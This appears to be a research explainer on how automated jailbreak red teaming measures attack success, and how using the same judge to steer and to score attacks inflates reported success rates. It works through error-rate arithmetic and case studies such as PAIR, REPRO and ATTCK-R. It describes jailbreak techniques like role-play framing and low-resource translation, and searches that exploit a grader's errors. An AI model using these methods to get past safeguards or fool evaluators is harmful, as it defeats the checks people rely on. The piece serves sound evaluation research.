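# Circularity between attack prompts and success judges in AI red teaming

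## How is the success of an attack measured, and what can tie the attacker to the judge?

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. However, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope of the work, its structure or the criteria for assessing it.

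Much red teaming concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the seed prompt, which is the forbidden request in its original form, from the attack prompt, which is the same request reworked to get past the safeguards, for instance as role-play.

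People used to write attack prompts and judge the results by hand. Increasingly, one language model writes the prompts and another judges whether they worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of attacks judged successful, so it is only as reliable as those judgments. If the two models are connected in some way, the measurement can become circular, because the prompts may get better at being judged successful without getting better at breaking the system.

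### From goal to verdict

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that discusses detective novels but must never give away an ending. The attack goal is to make it reveal the murderer in one particular novel, who is the niece. The attacker writes the prompts and can be a person, an algorithm or a model. The chatbot is the target. The judge decides whether a response counts as a success and can be a rule, a trained classifier, a language model with grading instructions, or a person. The success criterion is the written rule that the judge should apply, which here is "the response names the actual murderer".

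The attacker asks outright for the novel's ending, and the target refuses. The attacker then poses as a bookbinder who has to check that the last chapter is complete, and the target replies that the murderer was the gardener, without a doubt. That answer is wrong, so the target has not revealed the ending. The judge, a language model that has never read the novel, still records a success because the answer is specific and confident.

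Whether that verdict is an error depends on the criterion. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted to separate a model's safeguards from its competence, so their benchmark for automated red teaming, *HarmBench*, counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to do the forbidden thing, even if the code it writes has bugs. The gardener would count as a success under a rule like that. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies seldom state their criterion, which leaves nothing to check the judge against.

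### Counting attempts and counting goals

Mazeika and colleagues define the ASR for one goal as an average of verdicts:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here *y* is the goal (called a behaviour), *g* is the attack method, and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the *N* prompts it produces. The target *f* answers each prompt with a response of *T* tokens, or word fragments. The judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The target always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gets the same response. *T* is fixed at 512 because, with judges that look for refusal phrases, changing the response length could change the ASR by up to 30%.

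This formula counts attempts. Many papers count goals instead, and treat a goal as met if any attempt at it passed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write that version as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, t\le K_i : J(q_i,y_{it})=1\big]$$

where *q*ᵢ is a goal, *y*ᵢₜ is the response on attempt *t*, *J* is the judge, and *K*ᵢ is the number of attempts at that goal, up to a limit *K*. Say the library's attacker tries five prompts on each of ten novels, and eight of the fifty responses pass, spread over four novels. The share of successful attempts is 16% and the share of goals met is 40%. Both go by the name ASR.

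This difference has misled people. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. The 31% was based on a single response per goal, while the 89% was based on the best of 392. More attempts also give a fallible judge more chances to err, as the next section explains. Maple and colleagues used single responses and found that, across the eight models they tested, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain seed prompts to 18.65% under attack.

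### Kinds of judge

Early jailbreak studies often checked responses against a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and counted the attack as a success if none appeared. This method takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can avoid every phrase and still contain nothing useful.

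Safety classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories. Some researchers borrowed moderation classifiers, which detect toxic or harmful language. These don't measure whether the attacker got what they asked for, since a reply can be abusive but useless, or polite but harmful. Other researchers trained classifiers to predict, from the goal and the response together, whether the response fulfils the goal.

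A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions. Some prompted judges give a single overall verdict. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, which several groups use, the judge scores a refusal as zero and otherwise rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the two ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so ratings of 4 and 3 give (4 + 3 − 2)/8 = 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. Prompted judges may refuse to process harmful text, so Mu ran them on an "uncensored" model.

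Researchers check all other kinds of judge against human annotators. Human annotators are slow and expensive, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that they can produce false positives too. In one of the two datasets Mu used, three people labelled each response, and their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect.

Four possible responses from the library's chatbot show how these judges come apart.

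| The chatbot's response | Refusal-phrase list | Moderation classifier | Prompted model that has not read the novel | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines, with an apology | failure | failure | failure | failure |
| Chats about the author, names nobody | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Names the gardener, very confidently | success | failure | success | failure |
| Apologises, then names the niece | failure | failure | success | success |

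The true success rate, the share of responses that meet the criterion, is one in four. The phrase list and the prompted model both report an ASR of 50%, but their errors differ. The false-positive rate is the share of real failures that a judge labels as successes. It is two in three for the phrase list and one in three for the prompted model. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of real successes that a judge labels correctly. With only one real success, it is zero for the phrase list and 100% for the prompted model. Precision is the share of responses labelled as successes that are real successes. It is zero for the phrase list and one half for the prompted model.

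Gaps in practice can be as crude as these invented ones. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. One attack translates the request into a language that models have seen little of, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. For this attack, a refusal-phrase list counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94 (62.7%), and a prompted Qwen3 model with the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final responses from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or answering it.

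The results do not justify calling some judges strict and others lax. On DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the trained classifier found no successes and the prompted model found 56 out of 150. As the paper points out, disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. Part of the gap may also arise because the three procedures used different ways to pick a response to grade when an attack had produced several.

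### The judge in the search and the judge in the report

Chouldechova and colleagues supply notation that makes circularity easy to state. A jailbreaking method takes a system *L*₀ to practise on, a set of prompts *D*₀ to practise with, and a judge *J*₀ that marks which attempts are working, and it produces a set of ways to rewrite prompts. Researchers use these to rewrite the goals *D*, send the results to the target *L*, and have a judge *J* score the responses. The ideal criterion, *s*, would give the right verdict on every response, but nobody can consult it directly. Where the rule comes from a company's policy, *s* is roughly what an expert on that policy would decide. People want to draw conclusions about *s* from an ASR that was computed with *J*.

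*J*₀ is the in-loop judge, whose verdicts are used to guide the search for attacks, select attacks or stop the search. *J* is the final judge, whose verdicts are used to calculate the published number. A held-out judge is a final judge that played no part in the search.

Each of the three ingredients can overlap with the test, and the first two overlaps are fairly harmless. If *L*₀ is the same as *L*, the attacker has practised on the system under attack, which real attackers also do. If *D*₀ is the same as *D*, the result may not carry over to new goals, but the successes on the old goals are still valid. An overlap between *J*₀ and *J* is more serious, because no real attacker gains anything by fooling a researcher's grader.

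In the library example, the in-loop judge passes any confident name, so the search keeps the prompts that produce confident names. If the final judge checks the last chapter, the answers that name the gardener no longer count as successes. They still count if the final judge is the in-loop judge, or if it is a different company's model that hasn't read the novel either. Coupling therefore begins when *J*₀ and *J* are the same or make similar errors, and changing the judge helps only to the extent that it changes the errors. The result is usually called judge hacking, in which the judge's score rises but real success does not, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

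### Four kinds of coupling

The most obvious link is using the same judge to guide the attack and to decide whether it succeeded. Mazeika and colleagues found this in earlier work, including the well-known attacks PAIR and TAP, and warned that it can lead to overfitting on the test metric. The practice continues in *AMT-X* (2026), where feedback from a jury of three models is used to prune the attacker's list of techniques, and the same jury decides which attacks the paper reports as successes.

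Attacker and judge may also come from the same model family, and the risk is then mainly that both have the same blind spots. The usual worry, self-preference, is a judge's tendency to score output of its own model or family more favourably than other judges do. It applies to the target, which wrote the text being judged. In one *AgentRedBench* (2026) run, Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, was attacker, target and judge at once. As a check, the researchers had another judge (GPT-5.4) re-score the stored responses without rerunning the attack.

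A third link is shared training data or labels. In the paper with the 392 responses, a separate "attacker scorer" picked the best response before the judge saw it, but the scorer was trained in the same way as the judge, on different data from the same source. When Chouldechova and colleagues used the judge itself to pick the response, the ASR was only modestly higher than with the scorer. This may be reassuring, because separating the two made little difference, or it may mean that the scorer shared most of the judge's errors. Deciding between these readings would require independent labels for the responses.

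Finally, the same designer may write both the attack goals and the criteria for success. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts on political activities from a published set of 160, all of which the set's makers had classed as requests for policy violations. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Replacing the judge does not fix this if the new judge still relies on the designer's view of what is forbidden. Tests of judges can have the same problem. Mu acknowledges that each of the two human-labelled datasets used to compare six judges came from a team that had also built one of those judges.

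Coupling can also arise after a benchmark publishes its judge, because anyone can then optimise against it. Maple and colleagues cite this as a danger of open release and keep their own judge's component models, prompts and decision thresholds private. Outsiders then have to rely on published error rates and on auditors who are given access to the rest.

### When it matters

Some red teaming only has to find a failure, which Chouldechova and colleagues compare to an existence proof. If the attacker finds one response that names the niece, the library's staff can check it against the novel, regardless of how the search was steered. Coupling can still waste staff time on responses that name the gardener, and a search that stops at the first of these may never reach the niece. Finding only false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

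Circularity distorts the measured success rate because nobody reads every response, so the judge's errors are counted in the result. Suppose a new attack scores 65% and an older one 40%. If the final judge also guided the search for the new attack but not the old one, some of the 25-point difference may be judge error, and the two percentages don't show how much. Equal bias in both scores would preserve the ranking, but there is little reason to expect it, since attacks differ in how hard they search and targets differ in how often their responses mislead the judge.

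Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how far a single result can move belief under a fixed testing budget. For harms that occur often enough, finding no failures on a benchmark of modest size is stronger evidence than reproducing one failure. For rare harms, no passive benchmark of feasible size can provide the required evidence of safety. The argument extends to automated red teaming, where a procedure's value as evidence depends on how well it discriminates between hypotheses about the system, and attack success by itself has no evidential value. A tightly coupled attacker and judge could report a 90% success rate against a chatbot whether or not it leaks endings, so the library could not tell the two cases apart.

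## Why does searching against a judge raise the measured success rate?

A judge that rarely errs on single responses can still greatly inflate the success rate when the attacker makes many attempts, because a goal counts as met once the judge accepts any one response, rightly or wrongly. The size of the inflation depends on the judge's error rates and the number of attempts.

### One attempt

Let *a* be the true success rate when the attacker makes one attempt per goal. With TPR for the judge's true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

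$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Subtracting the true success rate *a* from the measured rate gives the bias, FPR × (1 − *a*) − (1 − TPR) × *a*. This is the share of attempts that fail but the judge accepts, minus the share that succeed but the judge misses. The two shares are equal when *a* = FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR). The measured rate is too high when *a* is below that value and too low when *a* is above it.

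Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems, where attacks on each succeed half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected ASR is 46% for the first and 60% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. False positives and false negatives would cancel if the true success rate were 40% for the first system and 75% for the second. Because the true rate is 50% for both, the judge understates the first system's success rate and overstates the second's. Anyone who saw only the two ASRs and the judge's accuracy would conclude that the second system is less safe.

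Error rates can differ like this because they depend on the text being judged as well as on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose rule-based and GPT-4-based judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studies systems that generate many answers to a problem and submit one that an automatic checker accepts. On one coding benchmark, the share of wrong programs that passed a fixed set of tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A false-positive rate measured on one target may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

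### Many attempts

Suppose the attacker now makes up to *N* attempts at each goal and stops at the first response that the judge accepts. Let *q* be the chance that the judge accepts a single attempt at a given goal. It is the same sum as before, TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*), except that *a* is now the chance of a real success on that particular goal. If the attempts are independent, the judge rejects all of them with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so the chance that the goal counts as met is

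$$1-(1-q)^N$$

For a goal that the target will never fulfil, *q* is the false-positive rate (FPR). A judge with an FPR of 1% has a 1% chance of passing such a goal after one attempt, 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Chouldechova and colleagues did the same calculation for a perfect judge and a target that complies on 1% of attempts, and found a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. A target that never complies and a judge that errs 1% of the time would also produce 98%, so the ASR alone can't distinguish the two cases.

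Most benchmarks mix goals that the target sometimes fulfils with goals that it never does. For example, a benchmark might have 100 goals, with a 10% chance of real success per attempt on 50 of them and no chance on the rest. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, which would be very good, the expected results are as follows.

| Attempts allowed per goal | Goals judged met (also the ASR, in %) | Goals where the accepted response is a real success | Precision |
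|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 83% |
| 10 | 37.2 | 29.4 | 79% |
| 30 | 60.8 | 43.5 | 71% |
| 100 | 81.7 | 45.5 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 45.5 | 45% |

The first attempts mostly add real successes. By the thirtieth attempt, the judge has passed nearly all the vulnerable goals, so the search continues almost entirely on goals that the target will never fulfil. Between the thirtieth and hundredth attempts, the judge passes 21 more goals, only 2 of which are real successes. At 100 attempts the ASR is 82%, while with a perfect judge it would be 50%.

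It may seem odd that precision falls at all, since each attempt is a fresh draw and the judge gets no worse. Iyengar's formula for this kind of search explains it. For a single goal, the chance that the search ends in a real success is

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a}{q}\,\bigl(1-(1-q)^N\bigr)$$

The fraction at the front is the precision on that goal, and it does not contain *N*. In the example, it is 91% on every vulnerable goal and zero on every impossible one, whether the attacker makes one attempt or a thousand. As the number of attempts grows, only the mix of goals among the acceptances changes. Iyengar also proves that the search loses no more real successes to false positives than *N* times the average FPR. This product is also a useful warning sign for inflation. At an FPR of 1%, it is 0.05 after five attempts, which is harmless, and 1 after a hundred.

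Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already observed the pattern in code. They let models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on that program. The share of false successes rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and only the hard ones were left. If a false success does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best policy for all four models was to stop after at most five attempts, even with free computing. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. The gap between automatic and manual grading persisted at every number of samples, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

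The safest targets therefore have the least trustworthy scores. With this judge, a target that never fulfils any of the 100 goals would still get an ASR of 63% after 100 attempts. The half-vulnerable target gets 82%, so a real difference of 50 points shrinks to 18.

The size of the inflation also depends on how the judge's errors are spread over the goals. The example assumes an FPR of 1% on every goal. If the judge instead always errs on one goal in a hundred and never on the rest, its average FPR is still 1%, but it passes about 1% of the impossible goals however long the search runs. Real judges presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and the average FPR alone is not enough to tell where.

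In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests against a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and scored every response with two classifiers. Granite Guardian accepted at least 90 responses to every request, while the HarmBench classifier accepted none for 5 requests. For 39 requests, the two never accepted the same response. Biroli then hand-labelled 97 responses to the 20 hardest requests that only Granite Guardian had accepted, and found that 2 were harmful. Granite Guardian's false-positive rate on those requests was about 1.4% per attempt. At that rate, it would count a request as a success after about 70 attempts on average, even if the target always refused.

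Those 20 goals may still have been met. If the labelled sample is typical, its rate of 2 in 97 implies about three real successes per goal over 10,000 attempts. But an ordinary search would have stopped at the first accepted response, which would almost certainly have been a false success. The score would then be correct, by accident, that the goal could be met, but it would badly underestimate how many attempts it takes to break the model.

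Chouldechova and colleagues tested plain repetition by sending 160 undisguised requests to the Llama 2 7B chat model. They sampled 50 responses to each request with the randomness set very high, and counted a request as successful if the judge accepted any of them. The ASR was 83%. An earlier study, which used a different judge and a single response per request, had reported 31%. They conclude, reasonably, that any new attack scored on its best of many attempts should have to beat plain repetition. But the two rates don't show how many of the added successes were real.

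### A second judge

One remedy is to have a second judge re-score the accepted responses. This helps less the more often the second judge also accepts responses that the first accepted wrongly.

After 100 attempts in the worked example, about 36 of the 82 accepted responses are false successes. If the same judge scores the responses again and gives the same verdicts, all 36 remain. If a second judge accepts 40% of the first judge's false positives, about 14 remain. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's and its FPR is also 1%, fewer than one remains. If the second judge also accepts 90% of the real successes in the latter two cases, re-scoring the same stored responses gives an ASR of 82% with the same judge, 55% with the partly independent one and 41% with the independent one.

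Published false-positive rates don't show whether two judges make the same errors. Two judges that each accept 1% of ordinary failures may accept the same 1% or have no false positives in common. Researchers need the second judge's error rate on the responses that the first wrongly accepted, and they can only get it by labelling some of those responses.

Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with the standard tests and graded them with the larger set. They note that if they had used the standard tests for both, they would not have seen the false successes.

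There is direct evidence that model judges share errors, at least on mathematics. Iyengar looked at 11,015 wrong answers to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, each graded by eight language-model judges. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The actual share was a third.

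Adding judges did little good on the maths answers. Iyengar compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such verdicts. The vote accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%), but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%). Because wrong acceptances rose by a larger proportion than correct ones (5% against 3%), the vote lowered precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the vote helped, cutting wrong acceptances by a quarter and raising correct ones by 7%. The figures themselves don't carry over to red teaming, because they come from maths and science answers and not responses to attacks. But they show that the benefit of a panel varies with the material, and that the number of judges is a poor guide to it.

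The effect of a second judge also depends on whether it is used during the search or only afterwards. In the example with 50 impossible goals, the second judge accepts 40% of the first judge's false positives. If it only re-scores the responses the search has stored, it can never pass more than about 20 goals, however long the search runs, because it scores just one accepted response per goal. If the search instead continues until both judges accept the same response, the pair acts as a single judge with an FPR of 0.4%. False successes then build up more slowly than with the first judge alone, but they still reach about 17 of the 50 goals after 100 attempts and 49 after 1,000.

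### Luck, steering and lost successes

So far the attacker has repeated its attempts without learning from them, and the judge has erred at a constant rate. The inflation comes entirely from keeping the acceptances and discarding the rest. In auction theory, this is called the winner's curse. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the seminal paper was a 1971 article by Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, who worked for the oil company Arco. Companies bidding for a drilling lease each estimate what the oil is worth. Even if the estimates are right on average, "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", as Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote in a passage quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*.

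*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a version without rival bidders, which is closer to an attacker picking the best of its own attempts. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, reproduced in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85.

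Researchers can remove this kind of error by running the winning prompt again many times and measuring how often the judge accepts the new responses, which were not selected for passing. In the worked example, a prompt that passed on an impossible goal would pass again only 1% of the time.

Many automated attacks do use the verdicts to decide what to try next, and this can raise the false-positive rate (FPR) itself. The search drops prompts that the judge rejects and builds on those it accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. If this raises the FPR on the impossible goals from 1% to 5%, the judge passes nearly all 50 within 100 attempts each, instead of 32. Rerunning the winning prompt no longer exposes the error, because the prompt now fairly reliably produces text that the judge misclassifies. Only a judge with different errors can expose it. Training an attacker model on a judge's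 scores is the most extreme form of this search, and a later section covers the experiments.

This second mechanism is closer to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart coined about monetary policy. The abstract of Goodhart (2006) states that a pattern that has held in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts using it as a means of control. In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart says he made the remark as a humorous, throwaway line at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Many economic relationships had weakened in the turmoil of 1973–74, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the ones that central banks had chosen as targets. A judge's error rate on ordinary responses is a similar pattern, and it may no longer hold when the judge's verdicts guide a search.

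Steering does not necessarily make the score worse, though, because the feedback that leads a search towards the judge's mistakes also leads it towards real successes. If steering raised the chance of real success on the vulnerable goals from 10% to 20% per attempt and left the FPR unchanged, precision on those goals would rise from 91% to 96%. Which effect is larger depends on whether real successes or convincing failures are easier to find, which will differ between weakly and strongly defended targets.

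Judges also reject real successes, which lowers the ASR. With a single attempt, the loss can be large. Iyengar gives an example from software repair, where an agent fixed 32.5% of the problems on its first try. When a model-based checker had to approve each fix, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second try.

More attempts repair most of this damage if the misses are random. Stroebl and colleagues point out that one can keep sampling until the checker accepts a correct answer. In the worked example, a judge that missed half of all real successes, instead of a tenth, would still pass essentially all 50 vulnerable goals within 100 attempts. A long search therefore tends to raise the ASR on balance, because later attempts make up for wrong rejections but not for wrong acceptances.

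Systematic misses, by contrast, persist however long the search runs. Suppose the judge had no false positives but rejected every real success on 20 of the 50 vulnerable goals, perhaps because the target always apologises before complying. The ASR would then stay at 30%, although the true figure is 50%. A search guided by the judge's verdicts would do further harm by abandoning prompts that were working.

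Wrong acceptances can also hide real successes, because they end the search early. In the worked example, the attacker stops at a false success on about 4.5 of the 50 vulnerable goals, although further attempts would almost certainly have produced a real one. Re-scoring the stored responses with a perfect judge would give a success rate of 45%, which is correct for those responses but 5 points below what the attacker could have achieved with a perfect judge from the start.

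## What does a success rate mean when the judge that steers the search also reports it?

If the same judge steers the search, stops it and determines the reported attack success rate (ASR), the ASR is the share of searches in which that judge accepted a response before the attempts ran out. The ASR therefore depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed, and an ASR of 100% means only that the judge accepted a response in every search.

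### The first designs

PAIR, an automated attack from October 2023, already used the same judge to steer the search and report its success. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) define the attacker's task in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* as finding a prompt *P* for which JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* is the target's response. Under that definition, any response the judge accepts is a success, even if the judge is wrong. A language model scores each response from 1 to 10, and the search stops at the first response that counts as a jailbreak. Otherwise the prompt, response and score go back to the attacker, which writes a new prompt. The first version of the paper reported success on all 50 goals against the open model Vicuna, on 62% against GPT-4 and on 10% against Llama 2.

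TAP, which Mehrotra and colleagues published two months later, follows several lines of attack at once and uses the judge's scores to choose which to continue. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *REPRO*, list GPT-4 as the judge for the published results of both attacks. Chao and colleagues later replaced GPT-4 with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Llama Guard both guided the search and scored the reported results, with a limit of 90 queries per goal.

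All six PAIR authors also worked on *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark with the opposite policy. To prevent overfitting, it bars anyone who submits an attack or a defence from using its final judge, Llama-3-70B. Alotaibi and Ahmed quote PAIR's rates on this benchmark as 69% against Vicuna and 34% against GPT-4, both about 30 points below the first version's figures. But the rate against GPT-3.5 is higher, at 71% instead of 60%. The benchmark has different goals and may have used different model versions, so these gaps don't measure the effect of withholding the judge.

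### A 100% success rate on 36 models

Alotaibi and Ahmed's own attack, also called REPRO, is the fullest recent case, partly because they describe its problems openly. In October 2026 they reported an attack success rate of 100% on 50 goals against each of the 36 models they tried. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, labels each response as complying or refusing. Its labels guide the search, end it at the first response it labels as complying, and determine the reported success rate. A vague, unusable answer counts as a success just as detailed instructions do.

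The paper points out that when Qwen3 wrongly accepts a response, the goal counts as solved and nobody looks at it again. It also gives a 95% confidence interval of 92.9% to 100% for 50 successes out of 50, but warns that the interval accounts only for the choice of goals, not for errors by the judge.

Such errors could matter most in long searches. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept query logs for 211 searches on five models. A search usually starts with a batch of 24 prompts, and the median search ended with that first batch. The longest took 5,589 queries. If the judge wrongly accepted one response in a thousand, independently each time, the repeated-attempt formula gives a goal that the target would never fulfil a 2.4% chance of passing within 24 queries and a 99.6% chance within 5,589. The judge therefore had few chances to err in most of REPRO's successes, but the claim of 100% depends on the few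 goals that took longest.

However, up to 8 of the 24 prompts in the first batch can come from a store of attacks that worked on earlier goals. A library of strategies, with their success statistics, also carries over from one run to the next. The paper therefore describes the 36 results as a sequence of runs, not as independent trials. Since "worked" means that Qwen3 accepted the response, a style of prompt that once misled Qwen3 could become a starting point for later goals and models. One weakness in the judge could then contribute to many of the 36 perfect scores.

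One experiment suggests that REPRO does not depend heavily on its stored attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested which parts of REPRO matter by running it on 50 JailbreakBench goals with the store switched off, the strategy statistics reset and a cap of 100 rounds. Its success rate was still 100% on GPT-4o-mini and 98% on Llama-3.3-70B. They attribute the one failure on Llama to the cap, because the uncapped search reached 100% on the same model. But the uncapped search used goals from another benchmark, AdvBench, and could draw on earlier successes, so the cap is only one possible reason.

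In the same experiment, removing any one of four main components left the ASR at 88% or higher. When a search can continue until the judge marks an attempt as successful, weak and strong methods can end up with similar scores.

### Unequal budgets

The stopping rule also makes it hard to compare attacks. On HarmBench, Alotaibi and Ahmed list success rates against Llama 2 7B of 7.5% for PAIR, 5.5% for TAP and 100% for REPRO. They ran only REPRO themselves and copied the other figures from earlier papers, which used different judges, model versions and query limits. They describe PAIR as designed for roughly 20 queries per goal, while Adaptive RS, another attack, may use up to 10,000. In some columns of their table, the older attacks target GPT-4 while REPRO targets GPT-4o.

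REPRO's logs show how much the query limit alone can change the success rate. In the run on GPT-4o-mini with JailbreakBench goals, the median search took 66 queries, so the attack would score at most 50% if it stopped after the first batch of 24. With the same goals and judge, it scores 100% if it runs until it succeeds.

Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest rerunning the rival attacks under one judge and plotting ASR against the number of queries. This would compare the attacks at equal effort. The judge's errors would remain, though, and would accumulate as the number of queries grows, and the attack that adapts best to the judge could still score highest.

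### Checking the accepted attacks

In one of two checks on Qwen3's verdicts, Alotaibi and Ahmed regraded REPRO's accepted attacks on JailbreakBench and HarmBench, using each benchmark's written grading instructions in place of their own. Every attack passed. However, they did not use the benchmarks' reference judges, Llama-3-70B for JailbreakBench and a trained classifier for HarmBench.

The paper also lists as a limitation that only accepted attacks were checked. This matters less if the aim is to find false successes, since these can only occur among accepted attacks. The larger problem is that a grader with new instructions may still make the old mistakes. The paper suggests a better test, in which people and a judge that played no part in the search grade a sample of the solved goals.

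For the second check, Alotaibi and Ahmed had Qwen3, GPT-4 and a Mistral model grade the same 365 stored responses with identical instructions. They report that Qwen3 was the strictest, and that GPT-4 was the more permissive judge in 54 of the 60 cases where the two disagreed. They conclude that replacing Qwen3 would raise REPRO's success rates, but their table of verdicts suggests the opposite.

| Judges compared | Both accept | Both reject | Only the first accepts | Only the second accepts |
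|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 and GPT-4 | 183 | 122 | 54 | 6 |
| Qwen3 and Mistral | 214 | 119 | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-4 and Mistral | 178 | 131 | 11 | 45 |

Each judge appears in two rows, so its total can be worked out twice:

- Qwen3 accepted 183 + 54 = 237 responses, and 214 + 23 = 237.
- GPT-4 accepted 183 + 6 = 189, and 178 + 11 = 189.
- Mistral accepted 214 + 9 = 223, and 178 + 45 = 223.

By these figures, Qwen3 was the most lenient of the three judges. Of the 237 responses that Qwen3 accepted, GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) and Mistral rejected 23 (10%).

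Swapped column labels would not explain the conflict. With the last two columns exchanged, Qwen3 would have accepted 189 responses according to the first row and 223 according to the second, although both rows cover the same 365 responses. The sampling also suggests that the table is correct. Alotaibi and Ahmed aimed for a sample in which 70% of responses had been accepted, presumably by Qwen3, since it was the judge in the original runs. That would be about 255 acceptances, much closer to 237 than to 189. The conflict is in the paper's first version, dated 11 October 2026.

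Subtracting 23% from REPRO's 100% would be wrong, because the sample covers only five of the 36 models, it was not limited to responses that ended a search, and GPT-4 makes mistakes too. The table's totals imply that the other two judges agreed in rejecting only 12 to 18 of the responses that Qwen3 accepted (5% to 8%). Still, REPRO presents Qwen3's strictness as its strongest evidence against inflated results, and if the table is right, that evidence instead suggests the results are inflated.

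Even a strict judge would offer limited protection, as they acknowledge, because it can be strict on a typical sample and still accept some false successes.

### Errors that change the rest of the attack

In a multi-turn attack, the judge's mistakes also affect what the attacker writes next. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) uses the model GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, which marks every response 0 (no violation), 1 (a violation) or 2 (a severe violation). The attacker receives each mark before it writes its next prompt. The first 2 ends the search and counts as a success. With eight turns per try and three tries per goal, the judge marks up to 24 responses, any of which can end the search.

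Suppose the library's chatbot hints that the murderer is a member of the family. A judge that has not read the novel may find this too vague and mark it 0, so the attacker drops the subject, although one more question would have led the chatbot to name the niece as the murderer. Suppose the chatbot then mentions the gardener's muddy boots and the judge marks that as a violation. The attacker keeps asking about the gardener until the chatbot names him as the murderer, and the judge records a severe violation.

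Someone who knows the novel can later re-score that final answer as a failure, but can't tell from it whether the abandoned conversation would have led to the niece.

Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this effect. They write that isolating it would take an experiment with a different judge in the loop, or people reading whole conversations, and they leave both to future work. Their results therefore don't show how large the effect is.

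Two of the paper's sample conversations show how this might happen. In both, the attacker asks for a neutral outline and the target supplies a generic one. The judge marks the response as a violation in only one conversation, which reaches a severe violation three turns later. The other never does. But the conversations had different goals, and the paper only summarises the responses, so this may be a coincidence.

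In ATTCK-R, a wrong verdict on one goal can also influence the attacks on later goals, much as REPRO's stored prompts can. After a success, ATTCK-R stores the tactics that seemed to work and reuses them, and after a failure it records what to avoid.

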